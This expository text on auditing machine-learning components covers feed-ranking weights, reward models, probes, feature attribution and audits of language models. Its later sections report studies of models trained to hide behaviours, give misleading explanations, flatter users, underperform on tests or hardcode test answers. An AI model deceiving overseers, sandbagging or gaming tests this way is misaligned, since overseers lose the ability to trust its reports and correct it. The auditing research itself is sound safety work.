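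An auditor can learn something from these numbers without seeing the network at all. Take two invented posts, and consider only three reactions:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, 2023 weights | Score, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.148 | 0.077 |
| Political insult | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.316 | 0.026 |

Under the 2023 weights, the insult wins comfortably because people reply to it. It loses under the newer weights because the reply weight fell by 63%, while the penalty for reports fell by only 37%. Anyone comparing the two lists can see that this change hurts posts that draw both replies and reports. It is harder to tell how the real feed changed, because X also replaced the network that makes the predictions.

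The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to have any effect, like the velocity weight in MountainCar.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that turn the sum into the final score. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and later ones at least 25%. The code can also raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for an original post when the author and the viewer follow each other. With that change, the political insult scores 0.776 and the holiday photo 0.227, so the insult ranks above the photo again. An auditor who read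 only the standard weights would get this order wrong.

The larger difficulty is that a single feature can cover very different behaviour. A "reply" can be congratulations or abuse, so a feed that forecasts replies perfectly can still favour posts that make people angry. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote a study of X's feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the feed is optimised for engagement and that types of engagement differ. Gregor Wiedemann argues in an opinion published by Leibniz-HBI that biases engineers once had to write into the code can now sit in the trained network, where reading the code won't reveal them.

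X's features are at least easier to check than most concepts, because the events they predict either happen or don't. If the network predicts a 1% chance of a reply for each of 100,000 pairs of viewer and post, about 1,000 replies should follow. The auditor could repeat this check for each political camp or language. The check requires X's records of what it showed to whom, and the published code doesn't include them.

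The published code might also differ from what X runs. In 2023, Narayanan pointed out that Twitter could not release its trained models without violating users' privacy, so nobody outside could run them. In August 2026, X's Keith Coleman said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders can run the ranker. X let outside researchers review the code before the release but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Elon Musk had promised in July that third parties would check whether the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders have to rely on X's word that its ranker uses the published weights.

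### Reward models for language models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training. The language model shifts towards answers that score well, and the reward model then scores the new answers, so the reward model is part of a feedback loop. It is usually a large network that returns one number for each answer. Several alternatives split that number into parts that a person can name.

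A *multi-objective* reward model resembles X's ranker. One network has separate heads for qualities such as correctness, politeness and length, each trained on human ratings, and a weighted sum combines their scores. In some versions, a second network chooses the weights for each question, so an auditor can read the weights for one question but can't assume they apply to the next.

A *compositional preference model* asks a language model to rate an answer on each quality separately, and fits the weights to people's choices between pairs of answers:

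probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …)))

Here a₁ and b₁ are the ratings of answers A and B on the first quality. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and politeness 0.2. If A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for politeness, and B scores 6 and 9, the sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred.

A *rubric* is closer to a hospital scorecard. For a question about chest pain, it might give an answer 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 4 for recommending a dose of medicine. A language model judges which conditions hold. These conditions are much more concrete than "helpfulness", so a doctor can check each of the model's decisions separately.

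Other designs put the weights on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Someone has to name these features afterwards, usually by looking at texts that activate them, whereas in a multi-objective model the human ratings determine before training what each head is supposed to measure. An autoencoder feature's name is therefore a guess, and the auditor has to test it before interpreting the feature's weight.

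All these designs have a weakness that an ordinary scorecard doesn't, because training pushes the language model towards any answer that raises the score. Suppose the judge in the compositional model gives 2 extra points for accuracy when an answer sounds confident. This adds 1.2 to the sum even though the answer is no more accurate, and the weights still look as sensible as before. The judge's ratings may even have agreed well with experts' ratings on answers from before training, if confident answers were usually right then. Training breaks the correlation between confidence and accuracy, much as the new controller broke a correlation in the house with two rooms.

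A check of the features on old answers is therefore out of date once training begins. The auditor has to collect answers from the newly trained language model, have experts rate them, and compare each rating with the corresponding feature. DAgger collects new records for the same reason. An auditor could also detect that a single opaque score had drifted from what people want, but named parts let the auditor see which part drifted. The engineer can then repair or remove that part, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong.

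### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum that predicts some property from a neural network layer's *activations*, the list of numbers the layer passes on. The property might be whether a sentence is true or where the ball is in Pong. A researcher fits the probe to activations recorded while the network processes many examples. The probe's weights are also visible, but its inputs, which can number in the thousands, have no names.

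The probe predicts a named property from activations that have no names. People can argue about a weight of 0.3 on "reply" in X's ranker, but they can learn almost nothing from a weight of 0.3 on activation number 1,207. The weight's size is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a probe uses only the first, with weights (1, 0). An engineer could make the layer output h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ instead, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The network would behave exactly as before, but the probe would need weights (0.5, 0.5) to give the same result. Activations can also act as suppressors, so a large weight doesn't locate the property, just as the weights in Haufe's brain recordings didn't locate the signal.

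A probe that predicts a property well shows that the activations contain information about it, but not that the network uses this information. The name given to the probe's output also needs the same scrutiny as a concept's name. A probe for the height of the ball in Pong could score almost perfectly on ordinary games by reading the height of the opponent's paddle. The auditor would have to test it on games with an idle opponent, where the paddle doesn't follow the ball. Even if the probe passed, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the controller uses the ball's position to choose its actions.

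## Feature attribution for components that are not simple

An auditor who cannot read a component can usually still run it. *Feature attribution* methods use this access to divide one output among the component's input features, giving a list such as "outdoor temperature +1, sunlight +0.5". People often misread such a list as the weights of a linear rule.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input:

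1. Make many slightly altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more influence to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the outputs and report its weights.

The weight a feature gets depends on how far the copies spread from the original input. Suppose a network sets a heat pump's water to 45 °C when the room is below 20 °C and to 25 °C otherwise, and an auditor asks about a room at 19 °C. If the copies stay within half a degree of 19 °C, the water temperature never changes, so the room temperature gets a weight of zero. If they spread evenly from 16 to 22 °C and all count equally, the best-fitting line falls by 4.4 °C for each degree of room temperature. An auditor who saw only the zero would miss that a slightly warmer room would cut the heating, and one who saw only the 4.4 might think the network lowers the water temperature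 gradually rather than in one step.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a vote needs a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

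When the method explains a model, the features take the place of the parties:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the model's output given only the features in group C. The sum runs over every group C that does not contain feature i, and the factorial factor is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i. With 30 features, there are over 500 million such groups for each feature. SHAP, the method the Madrid team used, estimates Shapley values instead of computing every term.

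For a weighted sum with independent features, the formula becomes very simple. Learning the value of feature i changes the expected output by the same amount whatever else the model already knows, so

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

A feature with a weight of 1 therefore gets an attribution of zero when it is at its average value, even though raising it by 1 raises the output by 1.

Suppose the average inputs to the three-feature heating rule from the start are 20 °C indoors, 10 °C outdoors and 100 watts of sunlight per square metre, which give a score of −0.5. With the room at 20 °C, 5 °C outside and no sun, the score is 1 and the heating comes on. Of the 1.5 difference, the outdoor temperature accounts for 1, sunlight for 0.5 and the room temperature for 0, because it is at its average. Yet if the room were one degree warmer, the score would be −1 and the heating would stay off.

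This also explains the low SHAP ranking of the desired temperatures in Madrid, since a setting that never changes is always at its average.

### Filling in the missing readings

A model normally has no output for an input with missing features, so the analyst has to define v(C). The *marginal* version replaces the missing features with values from randomly chosen records, regardless of the known features. The *conditional* version uses only records that match the known features. As Beechey and colleagues explain, the marginal version can give the model impossible combinations of values, while the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. They mainly use the conditional version.

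An auditor may have good reason to prefer the marginal one. In the old house where both rooms were always equally cold, the weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) gave the same output on every record. Suppose both rooms are 2 degrees too cold this evening, and 1 degree too cold on average:

| Weights | Marginal: living room, bedroom | Conditional: living room, bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
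| (5, −4) | 5, −4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The conditional version cannot distinguish the two rules because they differ only in states that the old thermostat never produced. The marginal version reveals the dangerous −4 because it includes combinations that were impossible in the old house.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, compares the input x with a chosen *baseline* input b, such as a black picture. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope of the output along the way:

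attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

Suppose f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the room is cold and x₂ is 1 if someone is at home. The output is 1 only if both are true. Both features equal t along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t, so its average along the path is 0.5. The same is true for x₂ by symmetry, so each feature gets 0.5. Shapley values give the same result because the feature added first contributes 0, the feature added second contributes 1, and each feature is second in half of the orders.

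The rule (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives each feature an attribution of 0.5 at (1, 1). If the resident leaves, however, this rule's output falls to 0.5, while the output of x₁x₂ falls to 0. The attributions don't show that neither feature of x₁x₂ has any effect alone. They also depend on the baseline. Using a cold, empty house, (1, 0), as the baseline assigns all the attribution to the resident and none to the cold.

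LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients also share a weakness of linear weights. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that all three give credit to suppressor variables.

### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when an auditor uses them to infer how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. The proof also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as neural networks easily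 can.

Two controllers can behave differently and still get the same attribution, even with only one feature. For example, controllers A and B each supply 6 kW of heat at a baseline room temperature of 10 °C and 2 kW at the current temperature of 20 °C. Controller A reduces the heat steadily by 0.4 kW per degree. Controller B reduces it to 1 kW by 19 °C, then raises it by 1 kW per degree as the room gets warmer. Completeness gives room temperature an attribution of −4 kW in both cases.

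An auditor who uses this number to judge whether a slightly warmer room would get less heat has to treat A and B alike. Answering "less" with probability p is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. These always add up to 1, so averaged over A and B, the auditor does no better than by tossing a coin. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because any curve in an additive model can contain such a bend. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the limit also affects finding features that a model shouldn't depend on and advising people which feature to change to get a different decision.

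This limit concerns the worst case, and a network that responds smoothly may be much less misleading than controller B. The limit doesn't apply to a model the auditor knows is a weighted sum. If the features are independent, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the weight, unless that difference is zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model repeatedly. At 20.5 °C, controller A supplies 1.8 kW and controller B supplies 2.5 kW, so one extra run reveals the difference. In Madrid, an auditor could have raised the desired temperature by a degree and compared the network's actions. Broad questions require many more runs. Ten features with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and the network could still produce bad actions between the settings the auditor tried.

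### What attributions are good for

Defenders of attribution can answer that it is meant to explain why an output differs from a typical one, not to predict the effect of a small change. On this view, zero is the right attribution for room temperature in the heating example, because the room was at its usual temperature and so that wasn't the reason for the unusually high score. Beechey and colleagues emphasise that Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit that meets a set of fairness conditions. Besides completeness and linearity, these require equal credit for features that always contribute equally and none for a feature that never contributes.

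That defence is reasonable, because a resident with an unexpectedly large heating bill may well want to know what was unusual about that month, and a list of weights wouldn't show that directly. However, the credit is unique only after someone decides how to fill in missing readings, and in the two-room house that decision changed the bedroom's share from −4 to 0.5. An auditor who wants to know what the controller will do next winter still has to test it in winter conditions.

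*Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator*, a paper on financial networks, notes that a developer can also build a model so that its SHAP or LIME attributions look harmless.

### Explaining an action, a prediction or a whole run

For a controller, the auditor must also choose which output to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the controller's *behaviour* (its choice of action), the *outcome* (such as the total reward it later collects) and *predictions* of that outcome. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. At one junction, the car follows a sign to the right, but the left-hand route is equally long. The direction on the sign affects the car's behaviour there but not the length of its trip. The distance on the sign may not affect the car's driving, but it helps an observer predict how long the trip will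 take.

Two cars that both turn right when the whole sign is visible can still get different explanations for that turn, because the explanation depends on what each car would do with less information. If a car would follow the direction whenever it could see it and otherwise choose at random, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets none. If either piece of information alone would be enough to make the car turn right, each gets 0.25.

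The difference between actions and outcomes matters most when some mistakes lose much more reward than others. On the freezing night in the VIPER example, a pipe reading may change the action from "off" to "on", which prevents a loss of 50 units of reward. On a mild afternoon, a faulty reading may cause the same change and lose 0.1 units. Attributing the action would give both readings about the same credit, whereas attributing the total reward would give the pipe reading far more.

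An earlier paper by the same team, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), called previous uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning incorrect or incomplete. The 2025 paper adds that earlier methods did not explain outcomes.

To estimate what a controller would do without a given reading, Beechey and colleagues average its actions over the states it visits in operation that match the remaining readings. The attributions therefore depend on the environment as well as the controller. If someone insulates the house, the same network will visit different states, and its attributions for the same reading can change.

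Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster approximation called FastSVERL. It can learn from records that another controller produced and update its estimates as the controller being explained changes.

### Saliency maps for game players

An importance map, like those for the Pong networks in the previous section, is also called a *saliency map*. A program can make one by blurring each small patch of a picture and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers have often used these maps to explain why a network made a particular move in a video game.

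Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed these explanations and found that many were subjective or impossible to disprove. They turned some into predictions and tested them by altering Atari games. In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Maps that highlighted the tunnel had suggested that the network recognised tunnels and aimed for them. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the team moved it, but it didn't do so reliably. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need a separate test. The Pong networks support this advice, since their maps didn't reveal the problem.

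### From Shapley values to a readable controller

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tried to turn attributions into a controller that people can read. Their method, later named SILVER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and compute the Shapley values of every feature in each state it visits.
2. Sort the states into one cluster per action, putting states with similar Shapley values together.
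3. Find points midway between clusters, where the network could choose either action.
4. Look up the states that produced those points and fit a linear boundary to them.

They applied it to networks trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. One of the resulting rules balances a pole on a cart by pushing left when

−0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018 > 0

and right otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ is the pole's angle and ω is how fast that angle is changing. If the pole leans right by 0.1 and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.127, so the rule pushes right and brings the cart back under the pole. All three rules reached the maximum score of 500 in a test of ten episodes.

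The MountainCar rule copied from the PPO network pushes left when 0.35x − v − 0.3 is positive. In the standard version of the task, x is at most 0.6 and v is at least −0.07, so the expression never exceeds −0.02. The printed rule therefore always pushes right, which can't get the car out of the valley. The A2C rule has the same fault. Yet Li and colleagues report that both rules outperformed the networks they came from. The researchers may have rescaled the features, or the printed numbers may be wrong. A reader can find the problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

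The Shapley values also contribute less to SILVER than its name suggests, adding only a way to select states near the boundary. Because Shapley values satisfy completeness, the values for each state add up to the chosen action minus the average action. With two actions, numbered −1 and 1, that total identifies the chosen action, but the auditor could have recorded the action directly by running the network.

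With more actions, that selection becomes unreliable, because one state may lie close to several clusters. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) therefore labels each boundary state with the action the network takes there. It uses one boundary point for each pair of actions, so 1,000 episodes of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, yield only 36 training examples. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, a tree made this way scored slightly higher than the DQN it copied but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states, so it describes the network poorly even though it may play well.

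Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, abandon the boundary points. They train the copy on every state the network visited and the action it took there, which is ordinary behaviour cloning. They still compute Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter. The copies are decision trees, linear regression (one weighted sum that predicts the action's number) and logistic regression (a separate weighted sum for each action). These are their rewards as a percentage of the network's:

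| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

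The table omits A2C for the two Atari games because those networks took the same action throughout, which any copy can match.

Linear regression fails because the action numbers have no meaningful order. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A weighted sum that moves gradually from 1 (left) to 3 (right) has to pass through 2 (main). Logistic regression avoids this by scoring each action separately.

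The DQN results for LunarLander also show that a copy should not be judged by agreement alone. The tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned less than half the network's reward, while logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned almost twice the network's reward.

For the Atari games, a neural network first condenses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers. In the Ms. Pac-Man tree, one path leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow these steps, but they reveal nothing about ghosts or pellets, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. LunarLander's trees are much more informative because their features are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One path leads to firing the main engine when the craft is falling quickly and not rotating much to one side. But the paper prints its trees cut to three levels,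 while the rewards in the table come from the full trees, so an auditor has no evidence of how well the short LunarLander tree would land.

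## How much can be read out of a large neural model

The game-playing networks in the previous section had few actions, and some had inputs with physical meanings. A language model has billions of weights and takes free text as input, but a decision it has learned may still follow a simple rule, such as rejecting every request while logging is off. To find out whether an auditor could recover such a rule, researchers need models whose rules they already know.

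### Training a known rule into a model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, to follow randomly drawn decision trees. Each input describes a case through ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numerical. The model answers one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. For the policy question, the fields include oversight level, logging and estimated risk.

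A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields, and every path has a question about each of them. A tree of depth 1 has one question, and a tree of depth 4 has 15 questions and 16 leaves. The team trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about a thousand wordings, and kept it only if it followed its tree in more than 95% of test cases.

A third of the models also learned to add a correct reason to their answers, as in "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give the correct answer with a reason from a different tree, which shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

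This design separates what a tool finds inside the model from what an auditor could learn by asking. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond the answers and explanations the auditor already has. If an explanation already settles every decision, I is zero and no internal tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits per decision.

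For each model, the team drew 100 cases at random and revealed the model's answers to ten. GPT-5.1 examined those ten, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 cases. The main tools were:

- **Prefilling**, which starts the model's reply with its answer and "because", and records the next ten tokens (words or parts of words). It needs no access to the model's internals.
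- **Gradient attribution**, which measures how strongly the model's preference for yes over no responds to small changes in the numbers representing each word, and adds up the results for each field.
- **RelP**, or relevance patching, a variant that changes how the calculation passes these effects back through the layers.
- **The logit lens**, which translates the activations of intermediate layers into words as if they came from the last layer.
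- **Sparse autoencoders**, from which the team took the highest-scoring features, each with an automatically written description.
- **Circuit tracing**, which maps how such features influence one another and the final answer.

The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points. Only the prefilling row uses the models' explanations.

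| Auditor's information | No explanation | Misleading | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| With prefilling | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| With gradient attribution | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| With RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| With the logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Vote among possible trees | 77.1 | 78.5 | 76.3 |

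Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when its explanations were faithful, but slightly worse than ignoring the explanations when they were misleading. In the conditions without a reliable explanation, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools gave no reliable gain, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by about two points in two of the three conditions.

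The last row is a program without access to the model's internals. It samples decision trees that fit the ten answers and combines their votes. Against models with misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. In that condition, knowing that the rule was a short tree therefore helped almost as much as the best internal tool, though an auditor of a real language model would rarely know this.

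Deeper trees were much harder to recover. Without explanations, RelP's accuracy fell from 96.6% at depth 1 to 90.4%, 70.9% and 60.8% at depths 2, 3 and 4. With the ten answers alone, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 83.9%, 64.5% and 57.2%. This is partly because ten cases are too few. If all 16 leaves of a depth-4 tree are equally likely, ten random cases reach fewer than eight of them on average. An auditor who knew every question in the tree but had to guess the answer at each unseen leaf would be right about 74% of the time.

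RelP was better at finding the relevant fields than its accuracy suggests. The team scored each written rule with F1, which reaches 100 only if the rule names every relevant field and no others. Without explanations, RelP averaged 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the ten answers alone. But an auditor who knows that price matters still doesn't know whether the threshold is $20,000 or $60,000.

### Why most of the tools failed

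If a model ignores a car's colour, a useful tool should give colour a low score, even though the model has to process the word "black" to read the sentence. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which field was being scored, and how much more came from whether the model's rule used that field.

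For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field was in the rule added 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%, and for plain gradients 5% and 19%. The autoencoder features selected by gradient reflected neither. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model decides, while most of the other tools mainly pick up how it represents the task. Linear probes, too, mainly show how the model represents the task rather than how it decides.

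The team also had Claude Code, a programming agent, try to improve the auditor. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours for around $600. The best version beat RelP by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder ones. This is plausible, but the setting wasn't equally easy for every tool. The autoencoders came from a public collection made for Gemma 2, not for the 720 fine-tuned copies, so they may have had no feature for a newly learned rule. The models were also small, and the inputs named every field that could matter, whereas in a real audit the decisive feature may be one that nobody has thought of.

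The auditor couldn't choose the ten cases either, which put questioning at a disadvantage. An auditor who could choose them could start from one case and change each of the ten fields in turn to look for those that affect the decision there. If price mattered, seven more queries could narrow its threshold from anywhere between $5,000 and $100,000 to a range of about $750. Zhong and colleagues call this kind of adaptive questioning a natural next step.

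### Audits of larger language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their auditor far more freedom to ask questions. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to researchers at one company. They then trained the models not to admit it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

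The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 52% to 58% with the three best tools. In each tool, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the replies, without access to the audited model's internals.

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training.

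The most encouraging case for sparse autoencoders involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone discussed a specific law. Through conversation alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one run out of 16. With an autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the behaviour in eight runs. The helper model's prompts did better still, with 15 out of 16.

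An investigator can also miss what a tool reveals. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, so some of the failures may reflect Haiku's limits more than the tool's.

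Two audit studies from 2025 are more favourable to examining a model's internals. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that a developer had trained into a model. This result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the exercise also introduced a method that uses only prompts. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors without internal access failed to identify models trained to underperform on tests.

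Minder and colleagues had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the new training data significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. This method could help an auditor who has already examined one version of a component and wants to know what retraining changed, but it requires access to both versions.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

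Better tools may read more from a network, but some questions about a model take a very long time to answer exactly, even for a computer with every weight. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, weighted sums with a threshold, and neural networks, all with yes-or-no features:

| Question about one case | Tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
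|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these features settle the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| With these features fixed, how many cases get a yes? | fast | hard | hard |

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

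Suppose a heating rule gives 5 points if the room is cold, 3 if someone is home, 2 if there is frost and 1 if it is night, and turns the heating on at 6 points or more. When all four are true, the total is 11. To find the fewest changes that turn the heating off, a computer removes the largest points first. Without the cold room the total is 6, which keeps the heating on, and with nobody home either it is 3, so two changes are needed. A cold room and someone home together give 8 points, which is enough to keep the heating on whatever the other features are. No single feature gives 6 points, so no smaller set settles the decision.

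Sorting the points doesn't help with counting. Here, 8 of the 16 possible combinations turn the heating on, but a rule with 60 features has more than a billion billion combinations. Counting is much easier when the points are small whole numbers, because the computer can add one feature at a time and record how many combinations reach each total. With 60 features worth at most 5 points each, there are only 301 possible totals. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is fast for weights of this kind, and that a good approximation is fast for any weighted sum. Neither method works for neural networks in general. A scorecard can therefore be easier to query than the more precise linear rule it came from.

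Auditors often need to ask about every possible case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that some of these questions are hard even for weighted sums, including whether a given feature can ever change a decision. The account fraud scorecard from earlier shows why. It gives 1 point for one sex and 5, 2 and 1 for its other conditions, and it flags an account at 8 points. Sex changes the decision only when the other conditions total exactly 7, as 5 and 2 do. If the card flagged accounts at 5, the others would have to total 4, which no combination does, so sex would never affect a decision even though it earns a point.

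With many features and long decimal weights, searching for the critical total can take exponential time. A computer can answer the same question quickly for a decision tree by comparing the leaves two at a time. Trees are harder in another respect, because a path may contain five questions when two of the answers would have been enough, and finding the smallest sufficient set of answers is hard.

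Combining simple models also makes questions about them harder to answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote between just two linear models is hard to explain, whereas several kinds of question can still be answered quickly for a small number of trees. Making each tree tiny doesn't help if there are many of them.

How hard it is to analyze an additive model depends on its inputs and the form of its curves. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) report in *Additive Models Explained* that finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient set is fast when each feature has only a few possible values. With continuous features, it stays fast if the curves are smooth polynomials but becomes hard if each curve is a neural network or a collection of boosted trees. The boosted-tree case can be easier if the trees for each feature have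 already been added up into a list of steps, as in a finished EBM, because a computer can go through the list.

These results describe how the worst case grows with size, so they are rarely an obstacle for a component small enough to read. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all even if the model is a neural network. A model can also be fast to analyze but too large to read. A tree with a million questions counts as fast in most rows of the table, and Barceló and colleagues stress that they aren't measuring human understanding.

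The limits matter more for large models, especially if a law requires exact explanations. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that explanations of what would have changed a decision are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. If a regulator demands the smallest such change for every decision, the operator of a large network may not be able to provide it reliably.

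### Training networks to be easier to read

Developers can also restrict a network during training so that it is easier to interpret afterwards. In the neural additive models that Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz studied, for example, a separate small network handles each feature, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. This makes it fast to answer several questions that are hard to answer for an ordinary network, provided the features have few possible values. But like any additive model without pairwise terms, it cannot represent effects that depend on combinations of features.

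One way to make a language model easier to read is to force most of its weights to zero, so that each unit receives input from only a few others and a researcher can trace the path to an output. Keeping the same number of working weights then requires much larger layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If only one weight in a thousand may differ from zero, the layer needs about 31,600 inputs and as many outputs to keep a million working weights. Its full table then has a billion entries, so hardware that cannot skip the zeros does a thousand times as much multiplication. Researchers must still name the remaining units and check those names.

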